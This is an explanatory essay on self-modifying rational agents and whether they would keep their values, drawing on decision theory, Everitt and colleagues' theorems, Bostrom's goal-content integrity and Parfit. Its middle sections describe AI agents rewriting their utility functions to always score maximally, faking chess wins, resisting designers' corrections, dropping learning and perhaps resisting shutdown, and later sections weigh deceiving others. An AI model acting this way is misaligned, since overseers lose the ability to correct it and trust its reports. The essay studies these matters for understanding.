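# Self-Modification at Arbitrary Granularity and the Normative Agency of Rational Agents

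## What is self-modification at arbitrary granularity?

Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change to its own values, beliefs, decision procedure or physical make-up. People often attempt it, with mixed results, as when someone takes up meditation to become less irritable. A single act of self-modification, called an edit, can change more or less of the agent at once. An agent's granularity is the size of the smallest part of itself that it can change separately. Human granularity is coarse, but philosophers and decision theorists have also considered agents without this limit, which could alter one belief, one desire or one step in their reasoning and leave the rest unchanged.

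Such agents are hypothetical. They matter to theory because most accounts of rational choice, and many accounts of what it is to act for a reason, assume that the chooser's character is already settled. That assumption fails for an agent that can rewrite its own character.

### The ordinary model of choice

An agent in standard decision theory has beliefs, which come in degrees and behave like probabilities. It also has values, which a utility function represents by giving each outcome a number. The agent faces several options. For each one it averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability if the agent takes that option. This average is the option's expected utility, and the orthodox rule is to choose an option whose expected utility is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the idea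 with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and put some numbers on the walker's preferences:

- Take the umbrella: 0.3 × 6 (rain, but dry) + 0.7 × 8 (sun, with a nuisance to carry) = 7.4
- Leave it at home: 0.3 × 0 (rain, and soaked) + 0.7 × 10 (sun, hands free) = 7.0

So the walker should take it. The numbers come only from the walker's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how, using a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until it is exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can't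 compare one person's 0.75 with another's without a further assumption about how the two scales line up.

This does no harm when there is only one chooser. But if the walker also has the option of taking a pill that removes the dislike of getting wet, the table needs a number for "rain, soaked, and perfectly content". The walker would write something near 0 when deciding, but something near 10 after coming home soaked, on a scale that need not share its unit with the old one. The ordinary model has no rule for this case, because it gives the person who chooses and the person who lives with the result the same utility function.

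### When an edit is one of the options

The simplest way to include edits in the model is to count them as part of the agent's actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) does this for an agent that acts in a series of steps. At each step *t*, the agent picks a pair, (*w*ₜ, *π*ₜ₊₁), where *w*ₜ is an act on the world, such as moving an arm, and *π*ₜ₊₁ is the policy that will select its next action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might face. In a variant of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead, and its policy follows from that. An agent that leaves itself unchanged is still making a choice, since it selects the policy it already has. Everitt and colleagues assume that any modification is possible at any step, which they acknowledge overestimates what real agents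 could do.

The model helps separate editing from learning. A policy covers every possible history, so an agent that behaves differently after new evidence may still be following its original policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not count standard learning algorithms as self-modifying, even though a program running one changes how it responds to a given situation. Similarly, a woman who stops trusting a friend after a betrayal has learned something, whereas she would be editing herself if she took a drug that left her unable to trust anyone.

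Mathematics also limits how arbitrary self-modification can be. The agent must choose its next policy by name, for instance by the text of a computer program. Each policy is itself a rule for choosing further policies, among other things, so if every policy were available as a choice, the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies must therefore lack names, and even an agent that can otherwise modify itself without limit cannot choose them.

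It is not obvious that an edit is one of an agent's options, because an agent cannot choose everything that could be true of it. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) proposes that an agent can do something, in the sense that matters to decision theory, if some available decision would result in the agent doing it. A decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. The definition refers to decisions in order to exclude cases such as believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. You could be in a state of mind in which you believe this, but you cannot get into that state by an act of will, so believing it is not one of your options.

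Schwarz's test gives a different result for an agent with access to its own machinery. If the agent can find and rewire the circuits that carry its beliefs about capitals, deciding to do so would produce the belief, much as deciding to wave moves the arm. Under this test, an edit is an option for any agent that has the means to carry it out.

In describing an option, an agent should not take for granted facts they are unsure of. Schwarz imagines someone who finds a shrub whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They happen to be blueberries, but it would still be a mistake to describe the option as "eat a blueberry". Blueberries aren't poisonous, so the calculation would leave out the danger even if the person were nearly certain that the fruit was tutsan. The right description is "eat a berry from this shrub". Similarly, describing a self-modification as "make myself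 braver" leaves out the chance of becoming merely reckless. The agent can choose to alter certain connections, and greater courage is a possible outcome, with whatever probability the agent is in a position to give it.

Fine control makes it harder to list an agent's options. Schwarz borrows from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey the case of an expert marksman who, in aiming, selects among thousands of slightly different joint settings without having a concept of any of them. An adequate list of options should distinguish all these acts without presupposing anything the marksman is unsure of, and he could hardly be sure which exact setting he had adopted. Schwarz proposes treating the options as something like bare labels, one for each available decision, which do not transparently describe anything. This may well make the calculation workable. But an agent that edits itself connection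 by connection would face the marksman's problem many times over, and it would presumably want to know what it was choosing in terms that mattered to it, such as losing a fear or keeping a friendship.

### From whole characters to single memories

Self-modifications vary widely in size. An agent might try to change its whole character, as when a person enters a monastery hoping to become someone else. It might instead change one value and care less about money. It might change a decision rule, for example by resolving never to give in to threats, whatever the consequences. It might also make a smaller change, to a single belief or memory.

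People have some access to all of these, but it is poor. Habits take months to form and bring other habits with them. A drug against anxiety acts on much of the nervous system and may blunt useful caution along with unwanted fear. Therapy can target a single memory, but only through hours of talk and rehearsal. Everitt and colleagues attribute these limits to both technology and knowledge. People could in principle modify their own brain circuitry, but at present they can manage only "crude modifications". Coarse methods therefore change several things together. The anxious person must lose some caution along with the fear or keep both, whereas finer editing could remove the fear alone.

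These levels are less distinct than they look in the list. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least where self-modification is impossible, every policy is optimal for some utility function, even if it is a contrived one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. A change of values can therefore produce any pattern of behaviour that a direct change of policy could. The boundary of the agent is also unclear. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) considers a machine whose designers have given it a revulsion against altering its own code. It might build a separate agent to run the altered computations, or add a new layer on top of the old code and make its changes there. Whether this counts as self-modification depends on what one considers part of the agent, but for many purposes the answer doesn't affect what happens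 next.

### Hyperplastic agents

The limiting case has a name. Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, calls an agent hyperplastic if it can alter any part of its physical make-up or functional organisation, as finely as it likes, without losing its agency or its power to make further changes of the same kind. He also uses the word "hyperagent". (The similarly named *HyperAgents* (2026), from Meta, belongs to research on AI systems that learn to improve their own learning, and is a different matter.)

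In Roden's example, an agent wants to be free of unpleasant memories associated with the taste of milk. A "merely plastic" creature such as a human being might need hours of cognitive behavioural therapy. A hyperplastic agent finds the groups of neurons and the pathways that carry the memories and changes the links so that the thought of milk no longer triggers them. It could change any other belief or value in the same way, by altering the physical states on which that belief or value depends. The neurons are only an illustration, since Roden does not assume that the agent is biological.

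Roden credits the idea to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an essay about the goals that generally intelligent machines would develop. Omohundro considered what such a machine would do with the ability to change itself, and argued that it would nearly always protect its existing goals. Roden asked whether talk of goals would still apply to anything that had this ability in full.

The definition requires fine-grained control over the agent's physical or functional structure. This does not guarantee that the agent can change its mind with the same precision, because a belief may depend on many physical details at once, and one detail may contribute to many beliefs. The milk example depends on the unstated assumption that the memories are stored in an identifiable place.

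The other detail, the clause about not compromising agency, is best read as saying that safe changes at any level of detail are available in every part of the agent, alongside harmful ones. If it meant that no edit could ever do damage, the agent would be unable to destroy itself, which is odd for something able to alter any part of itself. Roden's discussion also suggests the weaker reading. He supposes that at any given time a hyperplastic agent has an "Agenda", a set of aims for its self-alterations, and that it will want to meet those aims without killing itself or losing its plasticity. An agent that needs to avoid fatal edits must be capable of making them.

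Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, describes hyperplasticity as an ideal limit and allows that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours. He thinks the interesting question is how closely an agent could approach that limit. This seems the right approach, because the difficulties with bundled changes and altered utility scales arise for any agent that edits itself at all, and they become more serious as the edits become finer and more frequent.

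### Reasons and coherence

So far "rational" has meant choosing well by one's own standards. Philosophers also speak of reasons in a sense that does not reduce to this. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude, whether or not it moves the agent. A motivating reason is the one for which the agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates them with the case of a Chancellor, a finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If the Chancellor introduces it for that reason, the same fact is also her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She does what the normative reasons favour, but for a different reason.

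The corrupt Chancellor can be coherent. She wants to enrich her family, correctly believes that the tax will do so, and takes the necessary steps. Philosophers call coherence among an agent's own attitudes structural rationality. It includes, for example, intending the means to the ends one intends. A traveller who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and yet Amsterdam to Cardiff lacks it. She can trade her ticket around the circle, paying a little for the last swap, and end up with the original ticket and less money. We can see that something has gone wrong without knowing anything about the merits of the three cities. Decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is a theory of structural rationality. It concerns how beliefs and preferences cohere and leaves aside whether the desires are appropriate.

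Responsiveness to reasons requires more than good means-end reasoning. Suppose the unpleasant memories of milk come from an allergic reaction. The agent wants the discomfort gone, believes the rewiring will remove it, and goes ahead. Its means-end reasoning is faultless. But milk is dangerous to this agent and the memories serve as a warning, so it has a reason to keep them, or at least to record the allergy somewhere else first. An agent that recognised this reason and held back *because of it* would be exercising normative agency, the capacity to recognise normative reasons and act because of them. Holding back only because its tools were busy would not count, since the agent would have done the right thing by luck.

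Roden's definition protects a much thinner kind of agency than this. In the 2018 article, he treats an agent as a system that maintains itself and can exploit the world to survive. He contrasts this with personhood, which on the account he discusses requires being answerable to reasons. A hyperplastic agent could keep the thin kind of agency through every edit, but Roden argues that it would still lack normative agency.

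Two questions remain about such an agent. The first is what it would choose to become. Expected utility theory is the natural tool for this question once edits are included among the agent's options, and the answer depends on what the agent values now, what it believes its edits will do, and which utility function it uses to judge the results. The second is whether it would still be acting on reasons when it chose. Expected utility calculations can't settle this, because the corrupt Chancellor could pass every test of coherence. Nor does the stability of an agent's values show whether it responds to reasons, since it might keep its original values for a million years without ever responding to a normative reason, or change itself every week because it saw good reason to each time.

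## Would a rational agent keep its own values?

The usual answer in decision theory is that an agent able to rewrite its own values would, in most circumstances, leave them alone. It would judge an edit to its values as it judges any other action, by the effect on the things it values now, and coming to value something different would generally harm those things. When the argument is made exact, there turn out to be some agents to which it doesn't apply.

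### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro noted that most acts affect one situation, but a change to an agent's own workings affects everything it does afterwards. A better way of learning benefits the agent for as long as it exists, while a small mistake in rewriting its goals may make it act badly, by its current standards, for just as long. He imagined an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The agent would then work against its old goal, which is worse than neglecting it. An agent that foresaw this would refuse the new goal. Omohundro wrote that the way to do well by your own utility function is to "maximize your utility, not some other utility".

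The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form under the name "goal-content integrity". Spelled out, the version that Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, presents has six steps:

1. The agent has a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, and the goal concerns the future.
2. What the agent does later will affect whether the goal is fulfilled.
3. What it does later will depend on the final goals it has then.
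4. So the goal is more likely to be fulfilled if the agent still has it later.
5. The agent chooses among its present options by its present goals.
6. So it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals.

The conclusion covers only final goals. Someone who wants to read all of Balzac will drop a plan to visit a particular library on hearing that it has closed, but their values haven't changed. Discovering that one cared about something all along isn't a change of values either. Bostrom suggests that people often seem content to let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are and want their beliefs about them to improve. An agent determined to preserve its goals would need to work out early exactly what they are. Omohundro expected such agents to study themselves closely before editing anything, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published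 on his website, adds that they would want to write their utility functions down explicitly. A goal that exists only as a side effect of tangled code is hard to protect.

The reason in step 6 is instrumental, so the agent need not value its own constancy or feel anything about it. Bostrom therefore objects to Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower might sometimes resist. Filing a tax return is useful to people with all sorts of aims, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard makes the same objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and prefers to speak of instrumental actions. The distinction matters because an instrumental reason lapses when circumstances change. For example, an agent that could deter attackers by visibly coming to value revenge might serve its present values best by changing them.

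It also follows that the agent has no special reason to preserve itself. Bostrom thinks that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive, at least for software that can copy itself or switch bodies. An agent that only wants a certain forest to remain standing could accept deletion if its successor had the same goal and was at least as good at achieving it. Humans tend to see survival as more basic because most of us want to survive for its own sake.

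Steps 1 and 4 are open to question. Step 1 excludes an agent that cares only about the present moment, since it has no use for a future self that shares its aims. Step 4 assumes that keeping a goal promotes it, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what promoting a goal is. The obvious account is that an act promotes a goal by raising the probability that it will be fulfilled, but this requires a baseline for comparison. The article questions whether this account or its main rival, on which an act promotes a goal by fitting it in the right way, can support the dangerous conclusions that people draw from Bostrom's argument. Expected utility theory avoids part of the difficulty because it needs no baseline. The agent compares its options with each other and takes the one that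 scores highest. But we still have to say how the agent scores an option that would change the agent itself.

### Three ways to score an edit

In the model that Everitt and colleagues built, the agent chooses at each step both an act in the world and either its next policy or its next utility function. An edit of the policy changes how the agent will act and leaves its utility function and beliefs as they were. An edit of the utility function changes what its later versions pursue, and they adapt their conduct to match. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later steps by a factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, so that a point of utility one step away counts for *γ* now, a point two steps away for *γ*², and so on. The value of an option then has this form:

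value of an option = expected (utility of the next step + *γ* × value of all the steps after it)

The formula doesn't specify what measures the utility of the later steps, or which policy the agent assumes will be choosing its acts by then. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how each fills these gaps.

- A **hedonistic** agent measures each future step with whatever utility function it will have at that time.
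- An **ignorant** agent measures the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later acts as if its present policy would go on choosing them, even after an edit that replaces that policy.
- A **realistic** agent measures the future with its present utility function, and predicts its later acts from the policy that will really be in place.

Everitt and colleagues think that designers who forget about self-modification are likely to build a hedonistic or an ignorant agent. An agent will typically be ignorant if its designers assume that its actions can only affect the outside world. An agent that tries to maximise whatever utility it registers at each step, as in reinforcement learning, has a hedonistic incentive.

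Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The paper gives no figures, but we can suppose the agent plays ten games, with one point for a win, nothing for a loss, and no discounting. It expects to win eight if it keeps its goal, but we can suppose it would win none if it rewrote its goal, because every move would then seem equally good.

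| Agent | Predicted score if it keeps its goal | Predicted score if it rewrites its goal | Choice | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites | 0 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either | 8 or 0 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Keeps | 8 |

The three agents play equally well and know the same facts about chess. The hedonistic agent gives the future with the rewritten utility function the highest score because it judges that future by the new function. The ignorant agent uses the old function but assumes it would still play good moves after the rewrite, so it rates both futures equally. Only the realistic agent predicts that it will win eight games if it keeps its function and none if it rewrites it.

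The hedonistic agent prefers to rewrite its goal even though neither utility function ranks rewriting above keeping. Under the old function, keeping the goal scores 8 and rewriting it scores 0. Under the new one, both options score 10, because the function always returns 1, whether the agent wins its games or throws them away. The agent prefers rewriting only because it scores the future in which it keeps its goal with the old function and the future in which it rewrites with the new one, then compares the two scores. This comparison is well defined in the model because every utility function runs from 0 to 1. But that range is a stipulation, and nothing in the agent's preferences makes a point on the new scale worth a point on the old.

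### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result about each kind of agent, and their Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic one. Always installing the constant function is optimal for this agent, because it yields the highest total the model allows in every possible future. That total is 1/(1 − *γ*), or 10 when *γ* is 0.9. The result still holds if the agent foresees that it will stop trying to win, since nothing that happens on the board can lower its score. What it does after the edit is harder to predict. It might equally not mind being switched off or, in the worst case, care only about staying in existence to keep getting the maximum score, in which case it might be difficult to stop.

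By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that are identical except that they make different edits at some point. It therefore has no motive either to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and can damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and wrecks its computer as a case of self-modification. A rover with an ignorant value function would assign the same value to its future with a working computer as to its future without one.

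Theorem 16 formalizes goal preservation. Suppose the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic standard, using its original utility function *u*₁. Then at every later step, the act its current policy selects has the same value under *u*₁ as the act the initial policy would have selected.

The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally by *u*₁ so far and is considering a new policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, adopting this policy has lower expected utility than performing the same act in the world and handing over to its initial policy. An agent that is still choosing optimally will therefore reject the new policy. Whatever policy it does adopt must choose optimally at the next step too, where the same reasoning applies.

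The agent in this model can change itself in any way at any step, even into one that loves draughts or one that does nothing. The theorem concerns an agent that can make any edit but makes no harmful ones, because each would lose it something it wants. Everitt and colleagues therefore think it wiser to design an agent that doesn't want to modify itself harmfully than to try to make such modifications impossible, which would be hard with a very intelligent agent. The result also applies to agents with less power to modify themselves, since they have fewer chances to go wrong.

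The agent may still make harmless edits. It can rewrite its code to run faster, or adopt a policy that differs from the old one only where the two choices are equally good. It may even adopt a policy that prescribes absurd actions in situations its own actions will never bring about. For example, a chess agent that always opens with the king's pawn loses nothing by forgetting how to play the positions that arise from other openings.

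Hibbard had proved an earlier version of the result as Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent also picks an act and a successor policy together, and he showed that it will always pick itself as successor. The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor rewrite the agent's program, and that the agent keeps its current policy unless a new one would do strictly better. Hibbard thought this last assumption reasonable ("why go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement?"). He took it from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is better.

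The convention of never self-modifying without a strict improvement matters more than it appears to. An ignorant agent sees a tie between keeping its goal and wrecking it, so the convention would keep it safe even though it doesn't recognize the danger. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents for this reason. Hibbard showed that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas Theorem 16 covers *every* policy that is optimal by the realistic standard, however the agent breaks ties. It therefore rules out agents that avoid harm only because they have a habit of not modifying themselves.

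Hibbard also explained how an agent that never replaces its policy can still improve its model of the world. It compares how well different models fit its past observations, and this kind of learning is part of the framework from the start. Hibbard argued that the agent cannot judge a new predictive model by looking forward, because it would have to rely on its existing model to do so. However, looking forward is a sensible way to evaluate a change to its utility function, and when the agent does this, it rejects the change.

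### Does rationality require it?

Everitt and colleagues call part of their result "nearly tautological". The realistic value function is the expected amount of *u*₁-utility, given what the agent will really do, so an agent that maximises it naturally does well by *u*₁. The theorem contributes a proof that later policies inherit this success. It does not show that an agent ought to judge its future by its present values, which step 5 of the informal argument assumes. The hedonistic agent also maximises flawlessly, but it maximises a different quantity.

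The theorem therefore requires the agent both to use its present utility function and to anticipate what its edits will do. Summaries sometimes omit the second condition. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control over AI systems, states the result as if judging the future by one's present utility function were necessary and sufficient for safety. But the ignorant agent also judges the future this way and can still wreck itself, a risk the paper later mentions.

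*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) makes a more radical objection, denying that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all. Agents are instrumentally irrational when they fail to take the required means to a goal they have, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it. Before the book lover becomes a book burner, she does what her love of books requires. Afterwards, she isn't irrational to burn books, because she no longer has the goal of saving them. There seems to be no time at which she is instrumentally irrational.

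The argument for goal preservation was meant to apply to any intelligent agent, whatever it believed about morality. It therefore can't rely on the claim that becoming a book burner is wrong, even if she could have known this in advance. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a defender of the paper granted that an agent with such moral beliefs might have a reason to keep its goals.

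The formal model provides a better reply to the timing objection, because the edit takes effect one step after the agent chooses it. When the chess agent chooses, it still has its original utility function, by which its two options are worth 8 and 0. If it takes the one worth 0, it makes a mistake by the standard it has at that moment. The timing objection works against the weak principle that an agent need only take the necessary means to whatever goals it has at each moment, but not against the principle that an agent should maximise expected utility over its whole future, as measured by its present utility function. Someone who accepts only the weak principle can consistently say that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, but would still have to agree that an expected utility maximiser won't do it.

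### What the theorem assumes about the agent and its goal

In the model, the agent knows what each edit will do. The chess agent knows that typing the command will replace its utility function. If it typed the same command thinking it was an unusual way to move a knight, it would be in the ignorant agent's position for that edit, however carefully it weighed the edits it did understand. Everitt and colleagues describe relaxing this assumption, so that an agent has to learn what its self-modifications do, as an important next step.

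They also assume that the agent's utility function and beliefs are "modification-independent". If two histories contain the same acts in the world and the same observations, and differ only in the edits made along the way, the agent assigns them the same utility and expects the same observations to follow. This excludes an agent that wants to become compassionate for its own sake, and an environment in which other agents read the agent's code and respond to it. In either case, the agent could have good reason to change its values. An advantage of the assumption is that the utility function needs no penalty for self-modification. A penalty strong enough to block harmful edits might also block useful ones, such as a change that saves computing time.

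A similar restriction allows the opposite of goal preservation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal "basic" if it places no final value on the agent's having it. Its main theorem takes any basic goal and constructs a second goal that accepts updates from outside. Under a condition on how the environment works, an agent with the second goal can otherwise behave just as it would have under the first. This does not contradict Theorem 16, because the agent still maximises the goal it has, and that goal gives it no reason to resist correction. How hard an agent defends its goals therefore depends partly on their content, and steps 1 to 6 are best read as describing what happens when a goal does not address its own replacement.

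Theorem 16 holds whether or not the original utility function was a good one. Omohundro described a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is to make the number in the register as large as possible, the robot can increase the number and stop playing, and it will have kept its values perfectly. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent might tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened, and Theorem 16 does not rule this out. Later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, which *The Veto Variable* describes, uses cause-and-effect diagrams to find when a learning agent has an incentive to interfere with the process that issues its rewards. One familiar condition that removes this incentive is that the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function.

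"Harmless", then, means harmless according to *u*₁, and Everitt and colleagues list three ways in which this may not be what the designers wanted. If they made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist correction. If they meant the function to develop as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent may modify itself to stop learning, because a changed function would lead to actions that score worse under the current one. And if they built the agent to occasionally try unpromising actions to discover something new, it may remove this tendency, because such experiments usually lower expected utility.

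### Agents that make mistakes

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, which no agent in a complicated world could do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an almost perfect agent would make almost harmless edits for some kinds of imperfection but not for others.

Tětek and colleagues keep the model of Everitt and colleagues and give the agent a defect of limited size, *ε*. Its utility function, beliefs about the world, or discount factor may be slightly off, or the agent may know all it needs to and still choose options slightly worse than the best. For each defect, they calculate the most utility the agent could be losing at step *t*. They value this loss as of step *t*, without discounting it for how far in the future that step is.

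For the three defects of knowledge, the worst-case loss does not grow over time. Let *γ* be 0.9 again, so that a perfect agent could obtain at most 10. If the agent's utility function is wrong by up to *ε* = 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*), or 0.2. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01, the bound is much larger, about 1.65, but also stays constant. If its discount factor is wrong, the bound depends on how far it is from the right one, and again does not change over time. An agent with slightly mistaken beliefs still chooses perfectly given those beliefs, so it rejects every edit it expects to be harmful, and its successors inherit the original error without adding to it.

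If the agent chooses imperfectly, however, its possible loss grows over time. An agent whose choices fall short of the best by at most *ε* at the start could lose up to *ε*/*γ*ᵗ⁻¹ at step *t*, capped at 1/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* at 0.9, the cap is 10, so an initial error of 0.1 is one per cent of what the agent could achieve. The possible loss rises to about 0.29 by step 11, passes 1 by step 23 and is the full 10 from step 45, when the agent may be achieving nothing. Heavier discounting makes complete failure possible sooner. With *γ* at 0.5, the most an agent can achieve is 2, and an initial error of 0.1 allows complete failure by step 6.

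The growth comes from discounting. A loss at step 45 counts for very little at step 1, because the agent multiplies it by 0.9 forty-four times. An agent that tolerates a small shortfall today can therefore tolerate a disaster that is far enough away. Tětek and colleagues prove that such cases exist by constructing a series of policies, each of which names the next as its successor. The early policies all take the good act, but from a certain point on they all take the bad one. With the figures above, the agent takes the good act for 44 steps and the bad act at every step after that, yet the total loss, as the agent discounts it at step 1, is just under 0.1.

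An agent could perform 44 good acts followed by bad ones without editing itself, because a single fixed policy covers every possible history and could prescribe that sequence. Tětek and colleagues' comparison between agents that edit themselves and agents that don't makes sense if we think of the unedited agent as choosing afresh at each step, with an error no larger than *ε* each time. Such an agent never gets worse, because it always uses the same nearly reliable decision procedure. An agent that edits itself may be using a different procedure by step 45, and the only check that procedure passed gave step 45 hardly any weight.

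Whether the loss is real depends on why the agent discounts. If it truly cares less about later times, it has lost only 0.1 of what it wanted. Tětek and colleagues are more concerned with agents that discount for convenience, because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. Anyone who cares about the distant future for its own sake would then find it controlled by an agent that had been allowed to neglect it. These worst cases show that near-perfect choice at the start guarantees very little about the long run, though Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decline in this way or so quickly.

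When *ε* is zero the growth disappears, and Tětek and colleagues recover Theorem 16 with a shorter proof. Their version holds with probability 1 ("almost surely"), and they argue that Everitt and colleagues' stronger wording has counterexamples. The difference is small. A perfect maximiser has no reason to avoid an edit that does harm only after an observation it gives a probability of exactly zero. But if it gives every possible observation a positive probability, as the definitions in both papers require, no finite sequence of events can trigger that harm.

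Edits can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues about agents that can alter the range of hypotheses they consider and the rule by which they update. Changes that improve such an agent's performance now can undermine the statistical conditions for learning later. For instance, if the agent widens its range of hypotheses without limit, it may no longer be able to learn anything about new cases from a finite amount of corrective feedback. The agent might keep its final values but gradually lose the ability to learn what would fulfil them. A realistic agent that foresaw this damage would take it into account when deciding whether to make the edit, but an agent that chose a little carelessly might not.

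Tětek and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent aware it was prone to error would be more reluctant to edit itself, but they leave the question open. In their model, this knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent would have to reason about its unreliability with the same unreliable faculties.

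## When does it pay to change oneself, and can the change be made to last?

The proof that a realistic agent keeps its values assumes that nobody else reacts to its edits. But people often respond to what someone is like before that person has done anything. They lend money to the honest and hesitate to rob the vengeful. If others can see an agent's character, or guess it well, the agent may get more of what it now wants by coming to want something else.

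### Rational irrationality

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling. A man breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe full of gold. The police can't arrive for fifteen minutes. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family, because they could describe his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to prove that he is serious. The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he takes some. He soon tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. The robber now has no way to get the safe open, and he has less reason to kill the owner, who is too irrational to remember his number plate.

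By his own values, the owner was right to take the drug, although he behaves very irrationally while it lasts. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and uses it to show that acting on a motive can be irrational even if it would be rational to give yourself that motive and irrational to get rid of it. The owner's madness meets both conditions as long as the robber is in the house, because he would be foolish to cure himself. But when he asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them, he is still acting irrationally.

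Other cases do not involve an enemy, such as Parfit's example of Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She thinks it is rational always to do what is best for herself, so she regards these bouts of work as irrational. But if her desire were weaker, she would find her work boring and her life would be worse overall, so she accepts the exhaustion as worth it.

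Kate has to accept the harm her desire does her because her control over herself is coarse. With finer control, she could keep the desire at full strength all day and turn it down at six, before it harmed her, which would be a pure gain for her. The owner of the safe, by contrast, is protected only as long as he can't come to his senses. If he could do so at will, the robber would have a reason to keep hurting him until he did.

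### Deterrence by an agent that can edit itself

Suppose an agent has a neighbour who may attack it, and that it would lose 100 in an attack. If the agent has no disposition to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 0.5 and its expected loss is 50. If it installs a disposition to retaliate whatever the consequences, the chance falls to 0.05. Retaliating would add a further loss of 200 and recover nothing, so the agent would now lose 300 if attacked, but its expected loss would be only 0.05 × 300, or 15. By its present values, the agent therefore does better to install the disposition, even though it has no wish for revenge.

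Once the neighbour has attacked, the agent has lost the 100 whatever it does next. It would lose another 200 by retaliating and nothing by deleting its disposition to retaliate. An agent that can delete the disposition, and still judges its edits by its original values, will do so. A neighbour who foresees this has no reason not to attack, and the expected loss returns to 50.

| The agent's disposition to retaliate | Chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss |
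|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Installed, and the agent can't delete it | 0.05 | 300 | 15 |
| Installed, and the agent would delete it without the neighbour suspecting | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Installed, and the neighbour foresees that the agent would delete it | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |

Deceiving its neighbour would suit the agent best, with an expected loss of 5, so the neighbour should be suspicious. Parfit makes a similar point about promises. It may be best for you to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat, so the argument for really becoming trustworthy works only if you are "transparent", meaning unable to deceive others.

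Making the disposition impossible to delete is worth up to 35 to the agent, provided that the neighbour knows about it. Suppose the chance of an attack falls linearly from 0.5 to 0.05 as the neighbour goes from certain that the agent wouldn't retaliate to certain that it would. If the neighbour is only half convinced, the chance is 0.275, and an agent that is bound to retaliate can expect to lose 82.5, which is more than it would expect to lose with no disposition at all. Locking in the disposition benefits the agent only if the neighbour is at least about three-quarters sure that it would retaliate.

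An agent might also make the disposition last without a lock. If retaliation is only a reflex, the agent's values haven't changed, and they favour removing the reflex after an attack. But if the agent has come to value revenge for its own sake, and by more than the 200 it loses by retaliating, it will use its new values to decide whether to delete the desire for revenge. The argument for goal preservation then gives it a reason to keep that desire. Reversible control therefore destroys commitment only if whatever governs the agent's edits still serves the old values. An agent with fine enough control could leave that mechanism unchanged while changing everything else, so a careful neighbour would have to inspect the mechanism too.

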